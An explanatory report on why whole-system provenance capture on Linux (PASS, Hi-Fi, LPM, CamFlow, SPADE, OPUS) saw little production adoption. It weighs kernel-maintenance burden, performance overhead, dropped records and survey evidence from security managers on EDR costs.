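# Why whole-system provenance capture saw little production adoption

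## What whole-system provenance is and how far it has been deployed

The provenance of a file or network message is the record of where it came from and which processes (running programs) acted on it. Whole-system provenance extends this record to every process, file and network connection on a machine. The operating system, or a layer beneath it, records how they influence one another from start-up to shutdown, without any help from the applications.

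Someone who finds a damaged or suspicious file can use such a record to look up what produced it, and someone who learns that a file was bad all along can look up what it affected. The early designers had ordinary computer users in mind as much as security staff. In *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*, Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues (2006) describe how one of them spent hours before a deadline on a figure that kept coming out tiny, and fixed it by trial and error. The finished file's recorded history then made it possible to automate the fix. Later projects focused on tracing intrusions and showing that an organisation had handled personal data as the law requires.

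Research groups have built systems of this kind for about twenty years, nearly all of them for Linux. Few organisations appear to run one.

### One process, one file, one socket

To reach a file or the network, a process must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a system call such as `read` or `write`. When it does, software called a collector can record what passed between which objects. These records form a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and connections and whose edges are the flows of data or control between them.

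*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the graph with a process P that reads a file F, sends data over a socket S (its end of a network connection), receives a reply and uses it to rewrite F. With one node per object, the graph has arrows from F to P, P to S, S to P and P back to F. This is misleading because F becomes its own ancestor, and tracing back from the message P sent leads to the reply, which did not exist when the message was sent.

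The cure is to give each object a series of versions and to start a new one whenever data flows in. With versions numbered from zero, the same story looks like this:

| Event | New version | Where its data may come from |
|---|---|---|
| P reads F | P1 | P0, F0 |
| P sends data over S | S1 | S0, P1 |
| A reply arrives on S | S2 | S1, the remote machine |
| P reads the reply | P2 | P1, S2 |
| P rewrites F | F1 | F0, P2 |

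Every arrow now runs from an older version to a newer one, so no path can return to its start. A backward trace follows the arrows in reverse, from an effect to its possible causes. From F1 it reaches P2, then the reply in S2, and eventually the old contents in F0. From the outgoing message, S1, it reaches P1 and F0 but not the reply. A forward trace follows the arrows from a cause to its possible effects. From F0 it goes through P1 to S1, where data left the machine, and also reaches the rewritten file. A trace can continue on another computer. CamFlow, the system that Pasquier and colleagues built, identifies each packet by header fields that stay the same in transit, such as the addresses, the ports and the sequence number. This identifier usually links the receiving machine's graph to the sender's.

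Systems differ in how often they start a new version. CamFlow starts one at every incoming flow, which is simple and safe but produces a great many nodes. That was too many for PASS, the 2006 system of Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues, which normally waited until a program closed the file. Waiting allowed cycles to form. Suppose that process P reads file *a* and writes file *b*, while process Q reads *b* and writes *a*, and neither has closed anything yet. The arrows then run from Q to *a*, from *a* to P, from P to *b*, and from *b* back to Q. PASS checked for such loops before it added each record. When it found one, it merged the processes involved into a single node with their combined history, so the record no longer distinguished between them.

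### Dependency explosion

A collector can record that process P read F0 and then wrote to S, but not what P computed in between. The cautious assumption is that each output depends on everything the process has read so far. That is close to the truth for a short-lived command such as `sort`. It is unworkable for a browser or a mail server that runs for weeks, because every outgoing message appears to derive from every message that came in before it. *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) also describes the problem from the input side, where each input counts as an influence on every later output, and calls the result dependence explosion (also known as dependency explosion).

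Suppose one process converts 100 documents in turn, reading each and then writing its converted copy. Each copy depends on one document, so there are 100 true dependencies. The graph links each copy to every document the process had read by then, which implies 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 dependencies, 4,950 of them false. Without versions, the process would be a single node and every copy would seem to descend from every document, for a total of 10,000. Versions exclude documents read after a copy was written, but they can't show which of the earlier documents the copy depends on. A second program that reads only the last copy also inherits all 100 documents as ancestors, as does anything it then writes.

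Once two processes share a region of memory, they can exchange data without further system calls, so a collector at the kernel boundary can't record those exchanges. CamFlow therefore treats any flow into or out of such a process as also a flow into or out of the shared region. This avoids missing real flows but adds more links that may be false.

Some provenance links are accurate but unwanted. The PASS developers ran `sort a > b` and found `/bin/mount`, a program for attaching disks, in the ancestry of the sorted file. The link appeared because the Linux C library often reads a table of attached disks, which `mount` writes. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues thought the link was useful to a system designer but distracting to a user, and they supplied a tool for removing such branches. Finer recording would not have removed the link, because it was accurate.

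Finer recording reduces false links. TRACE, a system by Irshad and colleagues, divides a long-running program's execution into units, typically one pass of the loop that handles incoming requests, and links each output to the inputs of its own unit. To find these units, TRACE has to analyse and instrument the program, so it loses some of the independence from applications that makes whole-system provenance attractive.

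### Where the collector sits

Developers have tried four places for the collector, and the choice decides a good deal of what ends up in the graph.

PASS, which came out of Harvard in 2006, worked at the file-system layer. It intercepted system calls inside the kernel, attached records to the kernel's own data structures for processes and files, and passed them to a purpose-built file system that stored the history next to the data. For the file *b* in the `sort` example, PASS recorded the command line, the environment variables, the kernel version, the loaded modules and a reference to *a*. Keeping a file and its history together prevented them from being separated in backups or migrations, as can happen when the history is stored in a separate database. But PASS required changes scattered through the kernel, which the team later found unmaintainable.

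The second place is the set of Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks. These are fixed points in the kernel at which Linux calls security code before a process gains access to an object. Access-control systems such as SELinux use them to allow or refuse an operation, and a collector can use the same points merely to take notes. Three of the well-known systems did so:

- Hi-Fi was the first, in 2012. Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, in *Hi-Fi*, wanted a record broad enough for forensic work and showed that it captured a variety of malicious behaviour. It could not run alongside SELinux, however, so a machine had to give up a protection in order to gain a record.
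- Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) followed in 2014. Bates, Butler and Moyer, in *Linux Provenance Modules*, added a separate layer of provenance hooks that runs after the security hooks, so that both could operate. They offered it as a general platform and rebuilt Hi-Fi on top of it.
- CamFlow, in 2017, went back to the standard hooks and added one from the kernel's packet filter for outgoing network traffic. It runs after the other security modules, and an operation that one of them has refused therefore leaves no edge in the graph. It also offers selective capture, in which the user names the programs, files or event types to record and accepts that the graph is no longer complete.

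LSM hooks exist for access control, and some flows of data bypass them despite the hooks' reputation for completeness. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) recounts an analysis of Linux 4.3 that found hooks missing for certain operations on pipes, sockets and shared memory. Linux has since gained some of the missing hooks. Hi-Fi also used only 25 of roughly 170 hooks, as Bates and colleagues point out.

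System-call auditing needs no new kernel code. Linux has a built-in audit system, and its user-space program, auditd, logs whichever system calls the administrator chooses. SPADE, from SRI International, is the main provenance system that relies on it. According to Gehani and Tariq (2012), the project started in 2008 as a service for collecting, certifying and querying the provenance of data on computing grids, which are pools of machines that work on shared jobs. On Linux, SPADE turns auditd's log into a graph. This takes extra work because the log describes actions, while the graph needs objects. An audit record of a write does not directly give the file's path, so TRACE, which extends SPADE, has to maintain its own copy of the kernel's table of open files. Several calls may also do nearly the same job, so a collector that handles `read` but not `pread64`, which reads from a chosen position,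 will miss some reads.

Malicious programs can also falsify a log of system calls. Many system calls take a pointer to data in the program's memory, and the program can change that data after the collector reads it but before the kernel uses it. For example, the log may show a harmless file name while the kernel opens a different file. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one such pointer. LSM hooks are less vulnerable because they run after the kernel has made its own copy of the data.

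OPUS, which appeared in 2013, runs outside the kernel. It wraps functions of the standard C library, through which most programs make their system calls, and records each call. The method is portable and concentrates on file operations, with careful attention to versions. However, it records nothing from programs that do not load the library dynamically.

*ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) ran small test programs under SPADE, OPUS and CamFlow and compared the resulting graphs. In one test, an unprivileged user tried to overwrite the system's password file by renaming another file over it, and the kernel refused. SPADE's default audit rules cover only successful calls, so its graph contained nothing. OPUS recorded the attempt and its error code. CamFlow could in principle have recorded the refusal but did not. A security analyst would want a record of the attempt, but whether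 one exists depends on a choice a developer made years earlier for other reasons.

Most recent collectors use eBPF, a newer facility that lets an administrator load small, checked programs into a running kernel without changing its source code. eBPF mainly changes how collectors get into the kernel. They still attach to system calls or LSM hooks, as earlier collectors did.

The systems share a vocabulary. The World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 PROV data model describes provenance in terms of entities (files, packets), activities (processes) and agents (the users or organisations behind them). Its edges point back from effect to cause: an output file *was generated by* a process, which *used* an input file and *was associated with* a user. CamFlow extends this model, which most of the provenance community uses. But PROV does not specify what an operating system should record. Chan and colleagues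 show SPADE, OPUS and CamFlow producing three differently shaped graphs for a single successful `rename`. An analyst who learns to read one system's graphs, or writes a query for them, has to start again with another system's.

### Who runs it

Claims about adoption are hard to compare without a clear definition of what counts, so this section distinguishes three grades. *Continuous whole-system capture* means that a machine in ordinary use continuously records all processes, files and connections, along with the links between them. *Provenance graphs from reduced telemetry* also show links, but they are built from a chosen subset of events. *Plain event logging* produces a list of events, and the analyst works out the links afterwards. The boundaries between these grades are not sharp. SPADE comes close to continuous whole-system capture when its audit rules are broad, but plainly falls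 short with only a handful of rules.

Specialists agree that continuous whole-system capture has not been widely adopted. Bates and colleagues wrote that automated provenance collection had "failed to win acceptance in mainstream operating systems", in part because its developers could not settle on one general design. Three years later, Pasquier and colleagues wrote of the earlier whole-system capture systems that "none have been widely adopted". They blamed too much overhead, dependence on long-outdated kernels, too much data, and a design meant for a single system, though not every reason applied to every system. In 2021 Irshad and colleagues judged that earlier systems "have not been widely deployed due to their intractability and imprecision at scale". They were describing a broader group of systems, including tools that follow data through a program instruction by instruction. In 2026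 Houssel and colleagues still called the existing approaches to capture "not yet ready for production environments", and found that only SPADE, of the eight provenance systems they classified, was still maintained.

None of this testimony is based on a count. Most of these researchers were also presenting a replacement for the systems they wrote off, which is a reason to discount their claims a little. But two of the CamFlow authors had worked on PASS or LPM and were describing the fate of their own code. Houssel and colleagues, several of whom work at the telecoms operator Orange, compared existing tools and had no new system to promote. The uses that developers report are mostly in research. Colleagues of the CamFlow team in California recorded a distributed storage system to find its points of failure, and TRACE went through five staged attack exercises over four years.

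A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no census of deployments for this grade or the other two. This is only weak evidence that deployments are rare, because a company that runs or sells such a system has little reason to announce it in a research paper. The literature supports the claim that few deployments exist, but not that none do.

Building provenance graphs from reduced telemetry is well established in research, but it is unclear how many organisations have such graphs built for them. One research example, TRACE, captures only the system calls that carry data between processes, files and sockets, 47 of them at first and 66 by the end. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) cautions that a graph rebuilt from flat audit data is harder to make complete or correct than one that the kernel captures directly. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products are commercial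 security software that records selected events on each machine and raises alarms. They could adopt this form of provenance more easily than other forms because they already collect the raw material.

Plain event logging is common. Ma, Zhai and colleagues, in *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking*, describe Linux Audit as widely used in real deployments for diagnosing faults and for forensic analysis. They call it a causality tracking system, although auditd writes a flat log and someone still has to trace the causes through it. Houssel and colleagues describe newer recording agents based on eBPF, such as Sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon, as widely adopted and commercially backed. So operators do not object to kernel-level recording as such. But these agents typically watch for limited periods, during debugging or incident response, so their popularity is weak evidence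 of whether operators would be willing to record everything permanently.

Large organisations are also willing to track provenance. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes Meta's Unified Lineage System, which tracks data flow across graphs with billions of nodes. The system records which process produced which table, but excludes anything below the level of the dataset. It therefore doesn't meet the definition of whole-system provenance, because Meta deliberately gave up completeness for scale. Continuous, complete records of whole machines have not become widespread.

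The literature offers five explanations. The first is that the collectors reached so deep into the kernel that small research teams could not keep them working as Linux changed. The second is that continuous capture slowed machines and filled storage more than operators would accept. The third is that the output may have been too large and too full of false links for analysts to use. The fourth is that developers may never have shown, under real conditions, that a complete graph catches or explains enough to justify the trouble. The fifth is that endpoint telemetry, the reduced stream of events that EDR products record and keep, met most of the need at a lower price.

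## Kernel code that was too hard to maintain

The people who built the early collectors blame their own code first. Pasquier and colleagues recall that the PASS and LPM teams both struggled to keep up with new operating-system releases and eventually declared the code unmaintainable. Anyone who wanted to try either system had to run an old kernel that lacked newer fixes and hardware support. On this account, most operators never got to decide whether provenance was worth having.

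### Why kernel patches go out of date

Linux developers try hard not to break ordinary programs, but they don't promise to keep interfaces inside the kernel stable. They rename functions and rearrange data structures whenever they see a good reason, and they release a new version every two or three months. When they change something, they also fix whatever depends on it in the mainline kernel, the official version on which distributions such as Fedora and Red Hat base their own. Developers who keep their code outside the mainline kernel, or "out-of-tree", have to update it themselves.

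PASS and LPM both needed out-of-tree patches, which are lists of edits to existing kernel files. To apply a patch to a new release, a tool looks for the lines that surrounded each edit in the old release. If those lines have changed, the tool reports a conflict, and a developer has to study the new code and redo the edit. An edit that applies cleanly can still be wrong. If the new release adds a way to read files that bypasses the edited function, the collector keeps running but misses those reads.

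A patch that touches many files runs into this kind of trouble more often. Pasquier and colleagues compared each system's kernel with the plain Linux kernel of the same version and counted the existing files that differed, leaving out any new files:

| System | Linux version | Existing kernel files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 2.6.27 | 87 | 5,100 |
| LPM | 2.6.32 (Red Hat) | 74 | 2,294 |
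| CamFlow | 4.9.5 | 9 | 2,428 |

CamFlow changes about a tenth as many files as PASS, but slightly more lines than LPM. Its advantage is that its changes are confined to eight header files and one source file, whereas LPM changes 61 source files. The line counts for PASS and LPM come from the original papers, while the file counts come from the last available source code, so the two counts may describe different versions of the same system.

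Porting PASS to a new kernel series was such a big job that its developers did it only as part of writing a second version, which moved PASS from Linux 2.4.29 to 2.6.23. The second version took over two years and several dozen person-months. They estimated that about a third of the effort went on redesigning how PASS interacted with the kernel, a third on new features and a third on the change of kernel release. If "several dozen" means at least 36 person-months, the change of release alone took a year or more of one developer's time, and it would have given a university group little to publish.

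The PASS and LPM teams both wanted to move to newer kernels and expected the work to take many person-months, but neither team made the move. By 2019, Chan and colleagues were describing PASS as no longer maintained, and LPM as unmaintained and less portable than CamFlow.

### How CamFlow made porting cheap

CamFlow was designed to use existing kernel features without duplicating any of them. It uses two kinds of hook from the LSM framework. The kernel calls one kind when it creates an object such as a file or socket, which lets a security module attach its own data to the object, and CamFlow attaches provenance information this way. The kernel calls the other kind when a process tries to use the object, and CamFlow then records a flow. LSM has no equivalent hook for outgoing packets, so CamFlow takes that one from NetFilter, the kernel's packet filter. An existing facility called relayfs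 then passes the records to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which formats them and stores them or sends them on.

LPM's provenance hooks were a separate copy of the LSM framework, which the LPM team had to maintain. CamFlow instead uses the LSM hooks that kernel developers maintain. Pasquier and colleagues thought the framework was unlikely to disappear because, to their knowledge, most Linux distributions ship with a security module such as SELinux.

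The CamFlow team documented ten successive kernel updates from its own code repository, made between November 2016 and February 2017. Seven needed no changes. The largest, from Linux 4.4.38 to 4.9, altered 1,194 lines, including comments, but only 17 were in code specific to CamFlow. Eight lines conflicted because kernel developers had changed the LSM framework. The team estimated that keeping up with several major kernel revisions took a few hours in total.

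This is good evidence that the design made porting easier, though it covers less than three months and counts only edited lines. It leaves out the work of testing each new kernel, packaging it for users and dealing with their problems.

The small patch also left capture incomplete, because the standard LSM hooks miss some flows. The CamFlow team later wrote a further patch to the LSM framework to catch those flows, and versions from 0.3.3 onwards include it. The count of nine files comes from version 0.2.1, which predates that change.

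### Running beside SELinux

CamFlow had a rule against modifying the kernel but broke it in one place. Some security modules attach data to kernel objects through a pointer in the object's data structure, and each structure had room for only one such pointer. Linux allowed only one of these "major" modules at a time, along with any number of "minor" modules that didn't use the pointer.

SELinux is a major module, and so is CamFlow, because it has to keep provenance information with each file and process. To run both, the CamFlow team added a second pointer to several of the kernel's central structures, including those for files and process credentials. Without that change, operators would have had to choose between the two modules, as they did with Hi-Fi.

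Kernel developers were already working on a way for major modules to share these objects. Linux 5.1 changed how security modules stack. According to CamFlow's installation guide, whoever configures the kernel has to put CamFlow's module, `provenance`, at the end of a list of security modules. The kernel does not load the module if it is missing from the list.

The project now advertises that CamFlow can run alongside SELinux. Even with better stacking, users still had to replace their kernel, because an LSM of this kind has to be compiled into it. An administrator can't add one to a running machine as they might add a driver.

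### CamFlow after 2017

The CamFlow team's ultimate goal was to get provenance capture into the mainline kernel. Developers changing the interfaces it depends on would then have seen the code, and distributions could have offered it as an option in kernels they already supported.

CamFlow's code appears never to have been merged into Linux. The archived releases CamFlow (2019) and CamFlow (2021) both carry the description "Generates kernel patch for CamFlow Linux Provenance Capture", and a patch would be unnecessary if the code were already in Linux. In September 2026 the project's site still directed users to install a separate CamFlow kernel or build one themselves. The site has no record of the code being submitted or rejected, so it is unclear whether the kernel developers turned it down or never received it.

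CamFlow kept pace with Linux for several years. The latest release in the archive is version 0.8.0, from 2021. Cloudsmith's *Package Search Help*, a page on the service that hosts the project's downloads, lists what appears to be the latest kernel build, Linux 6.0.5 with CamFlow for Fedora 36, dated 31 October 2022. Unless there are later builds elsewhere, someone who installed the packaged version today would be running a kernel that lacks about four years of fixes.

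The developers call CamFlow actively maintained but describe it as an academic project with limited resources. They test it mostly in virtual machines and offer ready-made packages only for Fedora. Thomas Pasquier, the paper's first author, uploaded the kernel packages and is also the contact for users who have problems.

The few available download figures suggest a small audience for CamFlow. In January 2025, one page of Cloudsmith's list showed 25 of the project's 115 packages, each apparently downloaded between 2 and 129 times. These figures exclude people who compiled CamFlow from source, and may count one user several times. Still, they look more typical of a research tool than of software that organisations install across their servers.

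### Capture without kernel changes

A provenance system can avoid the work of maintaining kernel code by not having any of its own. *OPUS*, by Balakrishnan, Bytheway and colleagues, argued that the lack of an easily deployed, general-purpose system was a major barrier to the adoption of provenance. It called custom kernels, such as the one PASS needed, and custom kernel modules "unacceptable in production environments".

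OPUS instead wraps the C library, using a standard Linux feature called `LD_PRELOAD`. This feature loads the OPUS library first, so the OPUS version of a function such as `read` can record the call and pass it on to the real one. The user doesn't have to change the program or the kernel.

The kernel has a fairly small set of system calls, but the C library has many functions that lead to them. For example, a program can open a file with `open`, `open64` or `fopen`, and a collector that wraps only one of these will miss the others. OPUS mapped 180 library functions to cover the equivalent of 54 system calls. This avoided the problem of changing kernel internals, but it meant keeping track of a large library instead.

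After a year of building the system, Balakrishnan, Bytheway and colleagues listed the number of function variants among their main difficulties (*Report From the CoalFace*, 2014). Another was preserving the behaviour that the POSIX standard specifies for these functions. A wrapper has to return the same results and error codes as the original function. If it fails to open its own log file, for instance, it may overwrite an error code that the program was about to check. The team also stressed the need to switch interception off when something goes wrong at run time. This protects the program but leaves a gap in the record at a moment that an investigator may well care about.

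OPUS misses statically linked programs because they carry their own copy of the library functions. The team planned to cover these programs by rewriting their machine code as each one loaded, but that misses any system calls in code that a program generates later. Malicious software can also bypass the library by making system calls directly. These gaps may not matter much to a scientist who wants to know which files went into a figure, but they matter a great deal to someone investigating an intrusion.

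A more recent attempt had a worse problem, which was that some programs crashed when run with it. *Application-agnostic Provenance Auditing for HPC Systems Using libc Interposition* (Barnstorf, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Göttingen, describes a tool that used `LD_PRELOAD` to record file accesses and process relationships on high-performance computing clusters, the large shared machines scientists use for simulations. Barnstorf notes that these clusters almost entirely lack provenance recording, though reproducing results is a pressing concern there. The tool worked correctly with C and Python programs, including some that started complicated trees of other processes. But highly concurrent programs, which do many things at once, crashed consistently. One of them, the molecular simulator Gromacs, crashed even with a minimal version of the wrapper library, so the rest of the tool probably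 didn't cause the crash.

One student's implementation can't show that every such wrapper will crash busy programs, but a cluster operator has little reason to accept even a small risk of crashing other people's simulations for a record of their files. Barnstorf concluded that library interception can't be assumed safe in production, and recommended moving capture back into the kernel, using newer facilities that don't interfere with the programs they observe. Thirteen years earlier, the OPUS team had moved capture out of the kernel for a similar reason, to get operators to accept it.

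### Whether easier maintenance was enough

The maintenance burden accounts well for the fate of PASS and LPM, but less well for CamFlow's. PASS and LPM both depended on edits scattered across dozens of files, and both stopped at kernels that soon became obsolete. CamFlow's patch was far smaller, which seems to have helped its developers keep it running on recent kernels from late 2016 to late 2022, but there is still no sign that many organisations adopted it.

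This is not a clean test of the explanation, because CamFlow had other obstacles to adoption. It slowed some server programs by up to 22%. Operators may also have doubted that the project would last. Even if each update takes only a few hours, someone has to be available to make it for as long as anyone depends on the system. Universities and a series of research grants funded CamFlow, and a company planning to use it for ten years would have had good reason to ask who would still be building kernels by then.

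Operators may also care very little about the size of a patch. Whether a collector changes 87 files or nine, they have to replace their distribution's kernel with one from a research group. They may lose the distributor's support, and after each security fix they have to wait for the group to release a new build or make their own. If that is what deters them, CamFlow solved a problem for its developers without removing the operators' reason for not adopting it.

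The OPUS team's remark about production environments supports this view, but they offered no data and were arguing for a system that ran outside the kernel. The remark is too strong as a general rule. Many organisations install proprietary graphics drivers that include out-of-tree kernel modules, because they need the hardware to work.

Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG), a security tool that checks a running kernel for signs of tampering, shows that a project can also maintain such a module for years. It reached version 1.0.0 more than seven years after its first public release, according to Help Net Security's *Linux Kernel Runtime Guard hits 1.0.0 with major updates and broader support*. Because LKRG is a loadable module and not a patch, administrators can keep their existing kernel. Its developers must still keep porting it to new kernels, however. Solar Designer (2023), in *LKRG 0.9.7*,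 announced support for Linux 6.4 and 6.5 "and hopefully beyond". LKRG's survival is not evidence of how many operators use it, but it suggests that having to replace the whole kernel deterred CamFlow's users more than the presence of outside code did.

Inclusion in mainline Linux would have removed most of these objections, but it would have required agreement on a single design, and Bates and colleagues had found no such agreement. The small user base probably hurt too, since kernel developers have less reason to accept code that few people use, and operators have less reason to try code outside the mainline kernel.

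SPADE can work from Linux's own audit log, so its developers have no kernel patch to maintain and its users can keep their existing kernel. Of the systems Houssel and colleagues classified, only SPADE was still maintained, which fits the view that the other projects were abandoned because their kernel code was too hard to maintain. Long-term backing from SRI International may also have helped SPADE last. Yet even SPADE's reported uses are mostly in research, so operators must have had reasons other than kernel maintenance for not adopting it.

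## Running costs that operators would not accept

auditd spares SPADE's users a new kernel, but it can slow a busy server badly. A continuous record also needs disk space, and software that searches the record for attacks needs memory. On this explanation, operators could have installed whole-system capture but would not pay what it costs to run.

The best evidence of what operators will tolerate comes from *Are we there yet?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of provenance-based EDR, which links the events from each machine into a provenance graph to detect or explain attacks. The team interviewed ten security managers, then sent a questionnaire to a wider group of security engineers. They kept 37 of the 48 responses, rejecting any that took under 100 seconds or answered "I don't know" to more than half the questions. They also surveyed 20 research papers on provenance-based detection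 and measured three collectors and three detection systems themselves.

### What security managers said they would tolerate

Five of the ten managers worked for organisations that use EDR (ByteDance, Meituan, Peking University, S.F. Express and FiberHome) and five for companies that sell it (Tencent Security, Trend Micro, Sangfor, Rising and NSFOCUS). All of these organisations except Trend Micro are Chinese. One of the paper's authors works at Sangfor and several at Peking University, so two of the managers were colleagues of the authors. The managers also helped to recruit engineers for the questionnaire. Managers at European banks or US hospitals might have set different limits.

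The paper's introduction counts two adopters among ten teams, but its results list four, made up of two users (ByteDance and Meituan) and two vendors (Tencent Security and Trend Micro). The lower count probably leaves out the vendors. Either count is high for a technology that few organisations seem to run, perhaps because people with an interest in it were more willing to talk. The ByteDance manager described software that builds a limited graph around an alarm for an analyst to check, which gives little indication of how much ByteDance records.

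All ten managers complained about the load that EDR puts on the monitored machines, and eight ranked it as their most important consideration. They gave a range of acceptable values, which the questionnaire then narrowed:

| Cost | Range from the ten managers | Threshold from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of the monitored machine | 1–10% | under 3% |
| Memory on the monitored machine | 50–250 MB | under 100 MB |
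| Server memory for each monitored machine | 10–50 MB | under 20 MB |

These thresholds are less firm than they look. Dong and colleagues set each one at the most common survey answer, which for the first two was the lowest option offered. The question behind the 3% figure asked how much of the processor the EDR software may occupy, not how much it may slow other programs. On a 32-core machine, 3% of the processor is almost a whole core. Conversely, a collector can use little processor time overall and still delay every request to a web server.

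The server figure has another weakness. The questionnaire asked how much memory each respondent's EDR server needed and, separately, how many machines their team had to protect. The memory answers describe what existing products use, and operators might pay for more memory if a product did more.

### Why better detection did not offset the cost

All ten managers thought provenance-based EDR more effective than the conventional kind, yet six of them had not adopted it. Dong and colleagues explain this with a rule that they pieced together from the interviews. In principle, a manager wants to minimise

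overall cost = expected loss from successful attacks + operating cost,

where operating cost covers both computing and analysts' time. But nobody can observe the expected loss, because nobody knows which attacks a product will miss. The manager therefore tries the product on some test attacks. If it catches enough of them, the manager treats the expected loss as a constant and compares products on operating cost alone.

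Suppose the pass mark is 90% of test attacks. Product A catches 92% and costs $100,000 a year to run, while product B catches 99% and costs $150,000. Both pass, so the rule favours A because it is cheaper. Suppose also that attacks would cost the company $1 million a year with no product, and that this loss falls in proportion to the share caught. The expected loss is then $80,000 with A and $10,000 with B. Adding the running costs brings the totals to $180,000 for A and $160,000 for B, so B is the better buy. The manager can't work this out without knowing the $1 million figure.

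Such a rule disadvantages whole-system capture, whose main advantage is that it misses less. According to the managers, almost all existing provenance-based systems already passed their detection test, so a more complete record would not have improved their assessment of detection. It could still have helped by saving analysts' time, which counts towards operating cost, and the managers did find provenance graphs easier to interpret than isolated alarms. But the detection systems that Dong and colleagues tested mostly lost that benefit because they raised too many alarms or produced enormous graphs.

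The rule simplifies what ten people said in half-hour interviews. Two of them did name accuracy as a factor in their decision, though both ranked it last.

### Slowdown on the monitored machine

Researchers had paid little attention to how much collecting events slowed the machine, which was the overhead managers cared about most. Of the 20 papers in the survey, 19 took their events from someone else's collector and did not report the slowdown it caused.

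Dong and colleagues measured how much three widely used collectors slowed seven programs on physical and virtual machines with one to 32 cores. The collectors were auditd, Sysdig and LTTng, a tracing tool that runs as a kernel module. The table shows how much longer each request or operation took on the virtual machines for three of the programs: the web server Nginx, the encryption library OpenSSL, and Postmark, which imitates a mail server's file activity.

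| Program | Collector | 1 core | 4 cores | 32 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | auditd | 821.1% | 186.3% | 10.9% |
| Nginx | Sysdig | 68.1% | 21.2% | 7.2% |
| Nginx | LTTng | 26.3% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Postmark | auditd | 658.0% | 149.4% | 116.2% |
| Postmark | Sysdig | 98.8% | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| Postmark | LTTng | 12.9% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| OpenSSL | auditd | 6.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| OpenSSL | Sysdig | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
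| OpenSSL | LTTng | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The 821% figure in the paper's introduction means that Nginx took about nine times as long to handle a request on the smallest virtual machine, which had one core and 2 GB of memory. Each of these collectors does its processing in a single thread, so on this machine it competes with the web server for the only core. auditd does worst because it receives records from the kernel through Netlink, a messaging channel between the kernel and ordinary programs, and then does a lot of work on them.

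With 32 cores, the collector can have a core to itself, and auditd's slowdown of Nginx drops to 10.9% on a virtual machine, but it was 34.8% on a physical machine of the same size. Extra cores helped Postmark even less. It still took more than twice as long under auditd on the largest virtual machine.

Dong and colleagues conclude that no existing collector meets the 3% threshold, which is a fair summary for busy servers but does not hold for every program and machine. On the 32-core virtual machine, LTTng stayed under 3% for five of the seven programs, Sysdig for four and auditd for three. LTTng had the lowest overhead of the three on busy servers, but it is an out-of-tree module and needs regular porting.

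The measurements may understate the overhead in production, because each collector only wrote its events to a file in memory. A real system would also have to process them, store them on disk or send them over a network. The measurements could also overstate the overhead, because the tests ran the programs at full load, with 1,000 simultaneous connections for Nginx. Many real servers have spare capacity for most of the day, and their users might not notice the collector until traffic peaked.

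Memory on the monitored machine is a smaller problem. auditd used about 66 MB on every machine. Sysdig used 30 MB plus 8 MB for each core, so it exceeded the 100 MB threshold on machines with more than eight cores and reached 286 MB on the largest. That was less than half a percent of the machine's 64 GB, so exceeding the threshold there would be a weak reason to refuse Sysdig.

#### Why file and network work suffers most

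CamFlow's own benchmarks show a similar pattern, with smaller slowdowns. In 2017 Pasquier and colleagues ran it on a machine with a laptop processor and 6 GB of memory, recording the whole system. Building the Linux kernel took 2% longer and Postmark took 11% longer. Slowdowns in the Redis database ranged from 4% for storing a value to 22% for LPOP, which removes the first item from a list. The Apache web server handled 12% fewer requests.

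The 22% is a fall in operations per second, from about 1.44 million to 1.12 million. Each operation therefore took about 29% longer, which is the figure comparable to those in the table. The baseline for the Redis and Apache tests was a kernel with CamFlow built in but switched off, so the results exclude any overhead from building it in.

Overhead varies between programs because a collector does extra work on every system call (a request to the kernel), and some programs make far more of these calls than others. Pasquier and colleagues found that CamFlow doubled the time for `stat`, a call that looks up a file's details, from 0.39 to 0.78 microseconds. A program that makes 100,000 such calls per second of running would lose 39 milliseconds, or about 4%, while one that makes 1,000 would lose 0.04%. Mail servers and databases constantly open files and move data over the network, so they slow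 down more than compilers or encryption libraries, which spend most of their time on computation that requires no system calls.

The percentage slowdown also depends on how long the call itself takes. CamFlow added about 9 microseconds to `exec`, which starts a new program, far more than it added to `stat`. But `exec` already takes 287 microseconds, so the slowdown was only 3%.

#### Measurements from 2026

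Newer kernel facilities have not removed this overhead. Houssel and colleagues wrote small eBPF programs, each recording one kind of event, and measured the extra processor time they used. With programs attached to LSM hooks, recording new network connections added 0.89%, recording new processes added 1.13%, and recording file creation added 7.27%. A whole-system collector has to record many kinds of event at once.

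They also tested complete provenance systems, each on its own virtual machine with default settings. CamFlow added 45% to processor time in a test based on Postmark and 55% in a test with 50,000 web connections. These overheads are much higher than those from 2017, but they aren't directly comparable. Pasquier and colleagues measured Postmark's elapsed time, which doesn't increase when the extra processing happens while the program is waiting for the disk. The machines, workloads and kernel versions also differed.

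More damagingly, CamFlow lost 95% to 96% of the expected records in those two tests. At 96%, a record of 50,000 new files would contain about 2,000 of them. CamFlow's overhead would probably have been even higher if it had processed everything it dropped. SPADE lost between 91% and 99% across the tests. eAudit lost nothing, but it writes out a stream of events rather than building a graph.

When events arrive faster than a collector can handle them, it must either delay the programs it monitors or drop records. Bates and colleagues designed LPM to keep the history complete, even if that meant interfering with programs. They wrote that if the kernel can't allocate memory for a provenance record, the system call must not go ahead. An investigator would welcome that guarantee, but operators would see working programs fail because of the monitoring.

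### Storage

The managers were much less worried about storage than researchers have long been. The five vendors called storage an optional factor, and only one of the five users, Peking University, set any limit on it. The six managers who gave a figure wanted between 15 and 100 MB per machine per day.

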